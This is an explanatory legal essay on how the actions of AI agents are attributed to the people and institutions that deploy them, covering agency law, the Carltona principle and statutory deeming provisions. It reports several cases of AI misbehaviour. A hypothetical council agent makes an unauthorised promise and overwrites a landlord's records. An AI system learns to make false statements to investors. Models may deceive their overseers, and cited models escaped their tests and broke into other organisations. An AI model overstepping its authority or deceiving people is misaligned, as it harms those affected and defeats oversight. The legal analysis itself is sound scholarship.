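# Attributing an AI agent's actions to the humans and institutions that deploy it

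## What it means to attribute an AI agent's action to someone

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools towards a goal, without a human approving each step. Attributing one of those actions to someone means applying a legal rule that treats the action as that person's or organisation's own. Lawyers have long had such rules for companies, employees and government departments. These rules are harder to apply to AI agents, because an agent can deny someone a benefit, make a promise or damage a stranger's computer before any human has looked at what it is doing.

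In a hypothetical case, a city council uses an AI agent to handle claims for help with rent. One night the agent misreads a tenant's payslip and refuses her claim. It emails her landlord that the council will cover the rent until she can appeal. Then, while uploading a form to the landlord's computer, it overwrites his tenancy records. Nobody at the council knows any of this until the landlord calls the next morning.

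Attributing an agent's action to someone can mean saying who did it, who pays for it, or who must explain and correct it, and the answers can differ. If a statute gives the council's director of housing the power to refuse claims, the refusal may legally be hers even though she took no part in it. The software company that supplied the agent may have to pay the bill for the landlord's records if its contract with the council makes it liable for such losses. A caseworker in the appeals team may be the one who can explain the refusal to the tenant and reopen her claim, but only if the software company hands over the agent's log.

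Attribution concerns who did something, liability concerns who must pay for it or make it good, and accountability concerns who must explain and correct it. Attribution and liability can each exist without the other. If council staff connected the agent to the landlord's computer without testing it, the council may owe damages for their carelessness, and no court need decide whether the overwriting was the council's own act. The refusal may count as the director's and be unlawful, but English law gives no damages merely because a public decision was unlawful, so the tenant's usual remedy is a fresh decision.

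The council here is the deployer, the person or organisation that puts an AI agent to work. The developer is the company that built the underlying model, and several other firms may stand between the two. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the body that recommends law reform for England and Wales, lists seven steps from collecting training data to monitoring the finished system. A different firm, sometimes in a different country, can handle each step. The word "agent" is awkward because in law it has always meant a person who acts on another's behalf. Such a person is a "legal agent" or "human agent" here, and the software is an "AI agent". Unlike an ordinary chatbot, an AI agent takes actions. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) calls language models "copilots", which produce content on request, and AI agents "autopilots".

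### Three tests of traceable responsibility

Responsibility for an action is traceable only when a named person or office answers for the action, an outsider can link it to that name, and a record lets people explain and correct it.

The person named must be someone whom a court, a tribunal or a complainant can hold to account. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Legal Liability*, by the law firm Laytons, quotes UK government policy that liability for AI outcomes must always rest with "an identified or identifiable legal person". The council's director of housing would meet that requirement, but "the digital team" or "the system" would not.

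Attributing an action to a named party requires a legal rule that counts that kind of act as the party's own, and evidence that the particular act came from the party's AI agent. Both requirements are harder to meet when agents start other agents. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent designs and launches subordinate agents, which copy proprietary and copyrighted material on a large scale. The copyright owner cannot sue the software, and the user can argue that such a general instruction is too remote from the copying for it to count as the user's act.

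The Law Commission uses a visa application to illustrate the difficulty of establishing what an AI system took into account. An official deciding on a spousal visa must consider whether the applicant and the partner are in a relationship and must ignore the applicant's hair colour. A court can ask a human official what she considered. With an AI system, the technical details may be a trade secret, as they were in *State v Loomis*, a Wisconsin case about a sentence that rested partly on a risk score from a commercial program. Even with full access, experts may be unable to determine a model's reasons from its inner workings, and the model's own account of them may be unreliable. A log of the agent's instructions, the documents it received and the steps it took does not solve this problem, though it would often be enough to find an error such as a misread payslip.

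An organisation can pass one of these tests and fail the others. A statute can attribute every decision to an official even if nobody keeps a usable record. Even a perfect log does little to help the tenant if no one has a duty to read it.

### Why the law needs a rule

Only a legal person can hold a legal power or owe a legal duty, and an AI system is not a legal person. Mukherjee and Chang point out that current law treats AI systems as property, and Idaho and Utah have passed statutes that rule out personhood for AI. So the landlord cannot sue the council's AI agent, just as a passer-by injured by an animal sues the owner rather than the animal. The agent also cannot hold the director's power to refuse claims. The Law Commission raises legal personality for AI as a potentially radical reform, but doubts that current systems are advanced enough to warrant it.

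Attribution has never required the actor to be a legal person. Mukherjee and Chang note that slaves in Roman law were not legal persons, yet creditors could sue the master over a slave's business dealings. The master owed the full sum if the slave had acted on his direct orders. If the slave had made the deal while managing a fund entrusted to him by the master, the master owed at most the fund's value.

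The modern example is the company, a legal person with no body or mind, which can act only through rules that settle whose acts count as its own. *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), an appeal from New Zealand to the Privy Council in London, concerned an investment company whose chief investment officer had used its funds to buy a large stake in another company. A statute required anyone with such a stake to give notice as soon as they knew they held it. The board did not know about the stake, and the company gave no notice. The judges still held the company liable, because the officer's knowledge counted as the company's under that statute.

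Lord Hoffmann's judgment describes three kinds of attribution rule. Under a company's constitution, certain acts, such as a board resolution, count as the company's own. Under the general law of agency and vicarious liability, the acts of staff and representatives can also count. Where neither kind of rule suits a statute, the court decides from the statute's language and purpose whose act or knowledge should count as the company's. Lord Hoffmann wrote that there is "no such thing as the company as such" behind these rules. He also warned against assuming that an act attributed to a company under one rule is attributed to it under another. For example, a company that authorises an employee to drive a lorry does not become guilty of manslaughter when he kills someone by reckless driving.

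Each of Lord Hoffmann's layers depends on a human being who did or knew something, and when an AI agent acts, there may be no such person. The Law Commission gives the example of a company that lets an AI system write to investors with nobody checking the messages. The system learns that false statements bring in more money and starts to make them. Making such statements knowingly or recklessly is a crime in the United Kingdom, but no employee knew of them, and the company may have had no particular reason to expect them. Even assuming the company "made" the statements, a prosecutor may find no guilty state of mind to attribute to it.

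### Three legal models

A deeming provision is a statutory rule that treats something as true whether or not it is. Legislatures have written such provisions for official decisions. These provisions allow a minister or the head of an agency to arrange for a computer program to make a decision, which is then "taken to be" that office-holder's. Under such a provision, the refusal of rent support would be the director's decision, even though she had never heard of the tenant.

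Under the Carltona principle, a judge-made rule named after a 1943 English case, a decision by an official in a minister's department is legally the minister's own. The rule assumes that a human official makes the decision. If a central government department ran the rent scheme, its lawyers would have to argue that an AI agent can take that official's place.

The common law of agency and vicarious liability developed outside government, the first for dealings with third parties and the second for harm. In agency law, a legal agent acts on behalf of a principal, and what the agent does within its authority binds the principal. The landlord would use these rules to hold the council to the email about the rent. For his lost records he would turn to vicarious liability, which is liability for another person's wrong, typically an employer's liability for an employee's. Both sets of rules assume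 that a second person acted. The American *Restatement* of agency law, which Kolt quotes, defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, reached a similar conclusion about harm. According to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary by Whittaker, a member of its expert group, no one can be vicariously liable for an AI system's own failures, though an employer can be for an employee who misuses one.

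### How much a human sees

Human review matters to all three models because it provides human acts that a rule can apply to. At one extreme, a person approves every output before it takes effect. In the Law Commission's example, a medical professional checks an AI system's reading of a scan before the patient hears a diagnosis. The approval is an ordinary human decision if the person really checks the output, but often they do not. Operators watch a system less closely as it improves, which psychologists call automation complacency, and they come to trust it over other sources of information, which is called automation bias.

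People who oversee the system as a whole set limits on what an AI agent may do, sample its work, watch its error rate and keep the means to stop it, but none of them sees the tenant's refusal before she does. The human acts a lawyer can then point to are choices about the system, such as how many wrong refusals the council would tolerate. If nobody oversees the agent, the deployer's only act is deciding to switch it on. The Law Commission places customer-service chatbots close to this end of the range, since a human usually steps in only when someone escalates a complaint.

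By definition, an AI agent works without approval of each step. The reason is largely economic, since checking everything would use up the labour that the agent saves. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, note that system-level oversight is also costly, and that models may tell their overseers what they want to hear, or deceive them.

### The responsibility gap

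It may seem unjust to hold someone responsible for an action that no human saw or could have predicted. Matthias (2004) named this worry in *The responsibility gap*. Matthias starts from the premise that responsibility requires control, meaning that a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the results of normal use, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes.

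A machine that keeps learning while in use upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that records how hard each kind of ground was to cross, uses those records to choose its route, and falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on data it had gathered after landing. The fall need not be a defect, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias does not think society will give up such machines, since simpler programs cannot do the same work. He concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them.

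The usual reply is that designing, deploying and authorising a system are human acts, and that people did control those. Matthias allows in his footnotes that the maker of a learning lift might be responsible for selling it without proper warning of its dangers. American law recognises similar faults by a deployer. Gabison and Xian list negligent selection, which is choosing an agent without due care, and negligent supervision, both of which are the principal's own wrongs.

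Unpredictability is also a weaker defence than it sounds. In the Law Commission's example, a well-tested household robot injures an infant and nobody can discover why. Negligence requires only that the kind of harm be foreseeable, not the exact mechanism, and a robot that shares a room with an infant might obviously hurt one. The Commission describes the general difficulty by saying that with AI "unexpected outcomes are expected". According to Whittaker's summary, the Taskforce likewise concluded that developers and deployers are likely to be liable for harm from AI acting autonomously unless the harm was unforeseeable. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, reports that the Taskforce thought a developer more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input, which is close to the reverse of Matthias's conclusion.

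Courts have hardly begun to test this. After models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their tests and broke into other organisations, Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that nobody could yet be sure who was liable. The Taskforce is confident about English private law, but its statement does not cover public authorities' use of AI or the making of contracts through AI. In the invented case, that excludes the refusal and probably the email.

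The reply also depends on finding fault in an earlier choice, so it cannot help when there was no such fault, however well a court applies it. If the robot's makers took every reasonable precaution, they breached no duty, and a claim in negligence fails. The Law Commission observes that human conduct, too, causes harm for which nobody is liable, so such a gap is not always a defect in the law. But the tenant's difficulty is different. Proof that the council chose its software carelessly would not tell her whether a valid refusal exists or who must decide again. For that she needs a rule of attribution, which need not depend on the control that Matthias requires. Meridian, for example, had to answer for a purchase that its board knew nothing about and did not control.

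## The Carltona principle: officials' decisions as the minister's own

During the Second World War the owners of a factory went to court to stop the British government from taking it over. Under the Defence (General) Regulations 1939 the order had to come from the Commissioners of Works, whose head was the Minister of Works and Planning. An assistant secretary, a senior civil servant in his ministry, had made the decision for him. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943) the owners argued that the minister's power was itself delegated, and that a delegate may not delegate again.

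The Court of Appeal rejected the argument, and Lord Greene gave two reasons. First, ministers have too many functions to attend to each one in person. Ministries had made thousands of requisitions, and nobody could suppose that the regulation required a minister to study them all. Second, ministers answer to Parliament for what their officials do. They must also answer for leaving an important matter to somebody too junior, and Lord Greene said that complaints about that choice should be made in Parliament.

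### The official as alter ego

Suppose a statute allows the Secretary of State, the minister who heads a department, to refuse claims for help with rent. If a caseworker refuses a claim in the Secretary of State's name, then in law the Secretary of State has refused it, and a claimant who wants to challenge the refusal brings her case against the Secretary of State. No power has passed from the minister to the caseworker. Lord Reed stressed this in *R v Secretary of State for Justice* (2015), a UK Supreme Court case that lawyers call *Bourgass*, where he said that the principle is not agency as private law understands it and, strictly, is not delegation either. The official is usually called the minister's alter ego, or other self.

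*Delegations, authorisations and the Carltona principle* (2022), the Australian Government Solicitor's briefing for government departments, explains how delegation differs. A delegate decides in her own name and uses her own discretion, and the decision is legally hers. The person who gave her the power cannot tell her how to decide unless a statute allows it. An official acting under the Carltona principle signs for the minister and takes the minister's instructions. The factory owners lost because the minister had delegated nothing, so the rule against delegating twice did not apply.

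Australian courts adopted the principle but have been less careful to distinguish it from agency. In 2023, three judges of the country's highest court wrote of an implied power of "delegation (or agency)". The distinction can matter because a private agent's authority may end when the principal departs. In 1985, a Federal Court judge suggested that an official's authority would end in the same way when the office-holder left, if their relationship were one of principal and agent. In 2003, the Full Federal Court held that tax officials' authority survived a change of office-holder and that the general law of principal and agent did not govern it. The same question would arise for software that keeps deciding cases after the minister who approved it has left.

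The High Court of Australia has also applied the principle below the level of ministers. In *O'Reilly v State Bank of Victoria Commissioners* (1983), the Commissioner of Taxation had delegated to his deputies a power to demand information and documents, and the deputies had authorised their own staff to use it. The court upheld the arrangement. The tax office dealt with millions of assessments, and the judges thought the system would be reduced to chaos if the Commissioner or a deputy had to handle them personally.

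### When the minister must decide in person

The Carltona principle is an inference about what Parliament intended, so Parliament can exclude it. In *Oladehinde* (1991) the House of Lords considered whether immigration inspectors could issue notices of intention to deport on the Home Secretary's behalf. Three other provisions of the same Act barred anyone acting under the Home Secretary's authority from using particular powers. The deportation provision had no such words, and the House upheld the inspectors' notices. Lord Griffiths added that the decision-maker had to be "a person of suitable seniority" for whom the Home Secretary accepted responsibility; the two inspectors had 22 and 24 years' experience.

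Judges have disagreed about whether some powers are so grave that only the minister may use them, even when the statute does not expressly say so. *Re Golden Chemical Products* (1976) concerned a power to ask a court to wind up a company. Brightman J accepted that using this power could seriously damage a company, but he found no legal line between grave powers and ordinary ones. He said that ministers take some important decisions themselves for political rather than legal reasons. He worried that, in all but the most extreme cases, a test of gravity would leave officials unsure whether they could use a power.

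The UK Supreme Court took a different view in *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020). In 1973 the authorities in Northern Ireland interned (detained without trial) Gerry Adams, who later led Sinn Féin. He twice tried to escape, and courts convicted him for both attempts. The power to intern arose "where it appears to the Secretary of State" that someone was involved in terrorism, but a more junior minister had signed Adams's order, and there was no evidence that the Secretary of State had considered his case. In 2009 Adams learned from newly released papers that a government legal adviser had spotted the problem in 1974. The Supreme Court held that the detention had been unlawful and quashed the convictions.

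Lord Kerr relied mainly on the wording. One paragraph of the legislation gave the Secretary of State the power to make an order, and a separate paragraph allowed three ranks of minister to sign "an interim custody order of the Secretary of State". He saw no reason to separate the two steps if a junior minister could do both. The gravity of the power, which allowed detention without trial and possibly without limit, also supported requiring the Secretary of State to decide personally. The workload did too, since Merlyn Rees, who became Secretary of State in March 1974, had considered every such order himself. By contrast, in *Doody*, where the courts allowed junior ministers to set minimum terms for life prisoners, there had been 274 cases in a single year.

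Lord Kerr went beyond the unusual drafting at issue in *Adams*. He said, as a provisional view, that courts should not presume that the Carltona principle applies, but should examine the legislation's framework, its language and the gravity of the consequences. Many lawyers thought this unsettled the way government works. Landmark Chambers' *The Gerry Adams judgment* pointed out that officials had perhaps assumed they could act unless the statute clearly said otherwise. The Bar Council's 2020 essay *Medieval institutions and god-like technology* predicted that nervous officials would refer decisions to ministers. Its author asked whether a minister must now personally approve a breathalyser, since a badly calibrated one could put an innocent driver in prison.

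The blog post *Escape from Carltona?* (2020) was more sympathetic to the result. But *Reversing the Supreme Court's judgment in R v Adams*, by Ekins and Sir Stephen Laws, urged Parliament to legislate to protect the principle. In 2023 Parliament passed two sections which, according to Policy Exchange's *Misjudging Parliament's reversal of the Supreme Court's judgment in R v Adams*, were designed to reverse the ruling retrospectively. The critics have a fair point about uncertainty, though Lord Kerr's list of factors was not necessary to the decision. The list still matters for automated decisions, because a court that considers the gravity of a decision has a ready reason to insist that a human make it, for example when a tenant who loses help with rent could lose her home.

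### Bodies outside the minister's department

The prisoners in *Bourgass* had spent long periods in segregation. Under the prison rules a governor could segregate a prisoner for 72 hours, and anything longer needed the Secretary of State's authority. In practice a senior manager in the same prison gave that authority. Government lawyers argued that under the Carltona principle the manager's decision counted as the Secretary of State's own.

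The Supreme Court disagreed. A prison governor holds an independent office under statute and answers personally for how he uses its powers. Lord Reed cited an earlier prison discipline case, in which Lord Bridge said that a governor would rightly turn away any Home Office official who tried to tell him how to decide a charge. A minister who cannot direct a decision cannot sensibly answer to Parliament for it, so the reason for the principle no longer applies. The government had also given the court almost no evidence about the lines of responsibility between prisons and the ministry. Courts had previously accepted that staff of the Benefits Agency and the Highways Agency could act for the minister, but in those cases they had seen evidence of how each agency related to its department.

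Courts have sometimes applied the same reasoning to other public bodies. Cornerstone Barristers' *Delegation of functions* describes *DPP v Haw* (2007), in which the court found an implied power to delegate the setting of conditions for a demonstration, because there were many demonstrations to authorise and the conditions were technical. The court added that the official must be senior enough for the power being delegated. So a body outside central government may be able to rely partly on the Carltona principle, but it has to argue by analogy.

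### Officials who apply the minister's criteria

Even when a minister must decide in person, officials have to handle the incoming requests. In *Davis v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2023), the High Court of Australia considered how far officials may screen them. The Migration Act allowed the minister to replace a tribunal's decision with one more favourable to the applicant if he thought it in the public interest. Only the minister could use the power, and he had no duty to consider any request. In 2016 the minister instructed his department to refer only cases with "unique or exceptional circumstances" to him and to close the rest.

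Martin Davis, a British citizen who came to Australia in 1997, wrongly believed for years that he was a permanent resident. An assistant director in the department judged his case unexceptional and closed it without showing it to the minister. The High Court declared that this exceeded the government's executive power. In the leading judgment, three judges said that "unique or exceptional circumstances" approximated the public interest, so officials had been making the judgment that the Act reserved to the minister.

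The minister could still have avoided most of the reading, because the judges said he could decide in advance not to consider any request that failed objective criteria. The department's 2009 instructions had also avoided the problem for first requests, because officials had to give the minister a short summary of even the weak ones. Administrative Law Matters' *Personal Ministerial Powers, Delegation and Soft Law* notes that Justice Steward dissented, calling the 2016 system a "sensible administrative mechanism", but that all the judges accepted some form of sorting.

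*Davis* concerned human officials and a power that the Carltona principle could not reach, but its logic applies readily to software. A program that returns every request without a passport number applies an objective test. If a program instead scores each family's hardship and closes the files with low scores, it replaces the minister's judgment, even if the minister reads every file it passes on.

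### Could an AI system take the official's place?

The case for extending the principle to machines begins with Lord Greene's first reason, that one minister could not personally handle thousands of requisitions. A department may likewise be unable to handle millions of benefit claims without automation. In *A New 'Machinery of Government'?* (2023), Paul Miller, the New South Wales Ombudsman, accepts that this reasoning is general enough to cover at least some uses of automated tools. He also cites Katie Miller's argument that courts might extend the principle to attribute the work of "technology assistants" to a human decision-maker who can answer for it.

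*Around the Black Box* (Casale 2021, *LSE Law Review*) contains the fullest proposal. Courts have difficulty tracing a machine-learning system's reasoning. For example, a tool that police in Durham used to predict reoffending had 4.2 million decision points. Casale would have the court ask whether the minister was entitled to hand a particular decision to a particular system, which a judge can answer without looking inside the system. Ordinary delegation law does not fit, because a delegate takes on legal responsibility and a machine cannot. Under the Carltona principle, the responsibility stays with the minister.

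Under this proposal, permission would depend on how serious the decision is, how capable the system is, and how accountable the minister remains. Casale draws each factor from a case about human officials. Seriousness comes from *Adams*. Capability comes from *Oladehinde*, which required officials to be suitably senior, and Casale suggests that consistent output might stand in for years of service. Accountability comes from *Bourgass*, which required a clear line of responsibility. A court would examine that line more closely if a private firm had sold the system to the department. Machines could then make minor decisions but would face limits in fields such as predictive policing. Casale wants to extend the principle largely so that its limits apply to machines too.

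Two American scholars, Coglianese and Lehr, doubt that courts would treat the use of an algorithm as delegation. They say that a machine has no interests of its own, that officials set its goals, and that it resembles a measuring instrument. Casale replies that a learning system can find and act on patterns that nobody specified. This answers the comparison well, but it also weakens Casale's own case, because the less an official controls what the system does, the harder it is to call the system the minister's other self.

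Opponents of the extension can also argue that the need for someone other than the minister to decide most claims does not make it necessary to use a machine. Miller points out that under Australian authority the principle rests on necessity, and that a department cannot rely on it merely because sharing the work would be more efficient. A department that could hire caseworkers but prefers software has shown only that software is cheaper. The necessity argument for the extension would be stronger for a task that no workforce could manage.

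Lord Greene had in mind responsible and experienced officials, whom a minister can choose, instruct and, if necessary, remove. A minister can also choose an AI system, set its instructions and switch it off, and might have better evidence of its competence than of a new recruit's. But when the system decides, no person exercises the power. The Bar Council essay identifies *Oladehinde* as the main obstacle, because a machine is not a person of suitable seniority. It also questions whether a minister could devolve decisions to AI without first making sure that they were explicable, fair and unbiased, and proposes a statute that would require this.

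Lord Greene's second reason is easier to apply to machines, because a minister can answer to Parliament for a bad choice of software much as for a bad choice of official. But the courts ask what Parliament intended when it granted the power, and the usefulness of attribution is weak evidence of that intention.

### Lord Sales on machines and discretion

Sales (2025), a serving judge of the UK Supreme Court, warned in the lecture *AI and Public Law* against assuming that an official's implied authority under the Carltona principle extends to an automated system, or that an express power to delegate to a human allows "delegation" to a machine. Legislators have rarely thought about automated decisions, even when drafting modern statutes. The lecture, given on 5 November 2025, binds no court, but its audience was the government lawyers who advise departments on what they may lawfully do.

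Lord Sales said that a public body should first ask whether it has the legal power to use AI to make decisions. This may not be a significant problem where an official actively makes the decision with AI as an aid. If the human is outside the process, or oversees it without taking part in individual cases, the nature of the decision may have changed. A court would then have to ask whether the output is a "decision" in the legal sense, which in Australia, under *Pintarich*, requires a mental element.

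He linked this to two older rules about discretion, the power to use one's own judgment. A decision-maker unlawfully fetters her discretion if she follows a policy so rigidly that she will not consider an unusual case. She unlawfully gives it away if she lets someone else dictate the result. In *Lavender* (1970), for example, a housing minister refused planning permission because the agriculture minister objected, and the court held that the housing minister had not really made the decision himself. An automated system can lead an official into either error, by applying one statistical model to everyone or by producing answers that she accepts without thinking.

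Sales said that it may be unlawful to exercise a discretionary power through a system that the power-holder does not oversee. Automation could be lawful where a human can show that her oversight was meaningful rather than token, that she had the authority and competence to change the decision, and that she considered all the relevant data. An AI agent that refuses claims overnight cannot meet these conditions, because no human considers the claims before the refusals take effect. A nominal check may not meet them either. Casale cites an experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people who relied too heavily on a faulty automated aid were accurate 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for people working without one.

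Lord Sales suggested in the lecture that AI might serve as a triage system, raising red flags for an official to examine. This is riskier than it looks, because if the department acts on the unflagged cases without reading them, the machine has decided those. The Australian minister had this problem in *Davis*. The risk is smaller where a statute sets a fixed income limit and leaves nothing to judge, although the department must still show that it had the power to automate. Lord Sales also recognised that consistent treatment is a benefit, and that courts increasingly value policies that officials apply evenly.

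### Tracing the refusal of a claim

Suppose a central government department, rather than a council, ran the rent scheme from the opening example, and its AI agent refused the tenant's claim overnight. If the Carltona principle covered the agent, the Secretary of State would answer for the refusal. The tenant could sue without knowing which team or supplier was involved, even after a change of minister. If the principle did not cover the agent, the refusal would probably be invalid, and she would still be waiting for somebody with the power to decide her claim. Such a flaw can stay hidden for a long time. The Supreme Court quashed Adams's convictions nearly 47 years after the order that detained him. In an automated system, a flaw could affect every claimant the system had dealt with.

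Linking the refusal to a human act is harder. With a caseworker, the department can find out who read the payslip and under what authority she acted. The Australian Government Solicitor recommends that officials add their own names when they sign for a minister, although the law does not strictly require it. When an AI agent refuses the claim, the only people involved are the staff who approved the system, perhaps months earlier. The department could keep a log that connects the refusal to a particular version of the software, but the Carltona principle does not require it to.

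The principle does not give the tenant an explanation either. According to Lord Sales, English public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, though a statute or the demands of fairness may create one. Once a claimant goes to court, the authority must candidly disclose the relevant facts and its reasoning. Lord Sales would start that duty before the claim begins when the challenge is to an automated system. If there were signs of a systemic fault, he would consider requiring the authority to explain how the system works, and he would have judges extend the usual three-month time limit more readily. These are suggestions, and they would help only claimants who take legal action. Questions in Parliament might embarrass a minister over a bad system but would not reopen an individual tenant's claim.

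Private companies have no counterpart to the Carltona principle, which depends on a minister who answers to Parliament and officials who serve the Crown. Lord Reed expressly distinguished it from private-law agency. The council in the original example is not a minister's department either. English councils normally delegate powers to their officers under statutes, so Lord Sales's warning about stretching such statutes to cover machines applies to them directly. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, whom Miller quotes, has concluded that authority to use a machine is beyond doubt only where legislation specifically grants it.

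## Deeming provisions: statutes that make a computer's decision someone's decision

A legislature can pass a short provision to settle any doubt the Carltona principle leaves about whether a machine can decide for an office-holder. Australia's parliament did so for welfare benefits in section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999. The section allows the Secretary (the department's most senior public servant, not a minister) to have computer programs make decisions about benefits, and makes those decisions the Secretary's own. A 2021 presentation by the law firm HWL Ebsworth, *Automated decision making and administrative law*, reproduces the wording, and Services Australia's *Social Security Guide* still refers benefits staff to the section.

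### The wording of section 6A

The Secretary "may arrange for the use" of computer programs. This wording lets one office choose whether to automate, but it does not require a written arrangement, a public notice or a record of which program decided which claim. A claimant may struggle to find out whether any arrangement covers the program used to refuse her claim. The wording also does not limit the kind of program. It would cover a few lines of code that compare an income with a threshold and, on an ordinary reading, an AI agent that reads payslips and letters, although the drafters almost certainly did not have such an agent in mind.

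The program must run "under the Secretary's control", but the section does not define control. It might mean only the ability to switch the program off, or it might require the department to understand what the program will do and be able to correct it. The difference matters when a department rents an AI agent from a supplier who can replace the underlying model without asking. A claimant could argue that such an agent is outside the Secretary's control, so the section does not cover its decisions. Her argument has some basis in the text, because the deeming rule applies only to decisions made under a proper arrangement. But if she won, she might be left with no decision at all, which is not much better than a refusal.

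Programs may operate "for any purposes for which the Secretary may make decisions" under social security law. The phrase is broad because it does not distinguish arithmetic from judgement. A court might not read such general words as allowing a machine to exercise real discretion, given Lord Sales's warning about powers that legislators granted with humans in mind. The phrase also covers only decisions, and only those made under social security law.

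Under section 6A, a decision "made by the operation of a computer program" is "taken to be a decision made by the Secretary". The first phrase implies that a program can make a decision, which Australian courts do not otherwise take for granted. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins, 2018) describes the *Pintarich* case, in which a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive most of the interest on his debt. The tax office later told him the letter was a mistake and that he owed more. Most of the appeal judges found that nobody had made a decision, so he had no waiver to rely on. Section 6A makes that argument harder to use against a welfare claimant, though it would not help someone who received a letter that recorded no decision.

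The words "taken to be" settle only whose decision it is. The Secretary has not read the payslip, and the section does not deem the Secretary to have read it or the decision to be correct. If the Secretary would have broken the law by refusing a claim on certain grounds, the program's refusal on the same grounds is also unlawful, and the Secretary has to defend it. The Federal Register of Legislation's April 2015 copy of the *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* already lists section 6A, so the power existed before Robodebt. It did not make lawful the debts that this automated scheme unlawfully raised against welfare recipients.

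### The British version

Section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998, headed *Use of computers*, reaches a similar result without a deeming clause. It allows either "an officer of his acting under his authority", like the official in Carltona, or a computer to make decisions that belong to a minister, the Secretary of State. The section doesn't need to deem the computer's output to be the minister's, because the decision was already the minister's and the section only adds a way of making it. Parliament has therefore settled that a computer can take the official's place in British benefits decisions. It had not done so for every department, and taxpayers later challenged notices that HMRC, the tax authority, had issued by computer.

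The British section also requires the computer to be one "for whose operation such an officer is responsible". Being responsible for a computer's operation is different from being responsible for its decisions, so this officer may not be someone who answers for the refusal of a claim. A manager who keeps the servers running could meet the description without knowing anything about benefits. The section does not require the department to name the officer or to choose a senior one. Where a contractor may make the decision, the responsible person can be the contractor, who is further removed from Parliament. The Australian wording at least identifies one office, even if its holder is remote from the machine.

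### Substituted decisions and the drafting rules

Later Australian statutes give officials a way to undo a program's mistakes. Section 101B of the *National Health Act 1953* applies to Australia's subsidised medicines scheme. It covers any "administrative action" that the minister or the Secretary may or must take, whereas section 6A covers only decisions. The Act attributes the program's action to a "responsible person", who can then substitute a different decision. Administrative law often prevents officials from reopening a final decision, so without this power, an official who notices that the program misread a payslip may have to wait for the claimant to appeal.

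Section 101B also shows that a statute can attribute a program's action to one person and give control of the program to another. When the minister arranges for a program to act, the minister answers for the action, but the program runs "under the Secretary's control".

By 2024, Commonwealth legislation contained 46 provisions of this general kind, according to a government count that Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) cite in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to a Senate committee. The three, from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, complain that Parliament added the provisions piecemeal, many without any safeguards, and they want the government to audit them all.

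The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) advises departments seeking a new bill that they need express authority from Parliament if a system will itself make an administrative decision under legislation. A department must consult the Attorney-General's Department before asking for that authority, and should take that department's advice if the decisions call for judgement, such as whether someone is a "fit and proper person" to hold a licence. The office also expects provisions on transparency and other safeguards.

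According to the same guidance, every such provision must nominate, by position or title, a natural person who has ultimate responsibility for the decision. The office then lists the usual nominees: the minister, a senior official such as the Secretary, or, where a body has its own legal personality, "the entity itself". The last option conflicts with the rule, because an agency is not a natural person. A claimant can still sue the agency, but the provision no longer identifies an individual whom a parliamentary committee could summon to explain why the program went wrong. The note is drafting advice without the force of law, so Parliament can ignore it.

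### The disability scheme

An agency with its own chief executive officer (CEO) runs the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for care, equipment and other support for disabled Australians. In May 2026 the government introduced a bill to change the scheme and add a new power to automate. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Introduction into parliament* records that Parliament passed the bill on 19 August and that it became law the next day. The Federal Register of Legislation lists it as the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026), Act No. 66. It amends the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Act 2013*, and the Register's entry for that statute shows that some of the changes had yet to take effect in October.

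The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains the bill, including the new sections, to Parliament clause by clause. The CEO may arrange for programs to take administrative action, and the law treats that action "for all purposes" as the CEO's. The core resembles section 6A, but the new sections require the arrangement to be in writing and put the programs under the CEO's "oversight", where the older statute requires "control". "Oversight" seems the weaker word, but it is probably more accurate for a system that handles claims in bulk.

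The new power goes beyond earlier ones by expressly covering "evaluative determinations", which the Act defines as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or "a state of mind being formed". Brennan and colleagues believe no Australian statute had explicitly allowed this before.

A further condition rules out much of what that definition seems to allow. Before a program can make an evaluative determination, the CEO must issue a "standard operating procedure instrument", a public document that works as a decision tree, listing circumstances and the result that must always follow from each. The CEO must be satisfied that each circumstance is objective enough for a program to detect. A case that fits none of them goes to a human. In the department's example, a program can approve a claim for a piece of equipment if the item costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved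 list and matches the person's existing plan.

For now the power covers only four sections of the disability statute, which deal with grouping supports in older plans, claims and payments, and maximum prices. The minister can add other sections by an instrument that either house of Parliament may strike down. If an added section involves evaluative determinations, the minister must first be satisfied that automating it is appropriate. The department is already considering adding the rules on an applicant's age and residence.

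### What it means to deem a state of mind

Many statutes make a power depend on what the decision-maker thinks. Under section 45A of the disability statute, the agency cannot pay a claim unless the CEO is satisfied that the right person made it, on the right form and in time. When a human official refuses a claim, a court can ask whether she really formed that view and on what basis. A program can compare two dates, but it is unclear what it would mean for the program to be satisfied that a claim was made in time.

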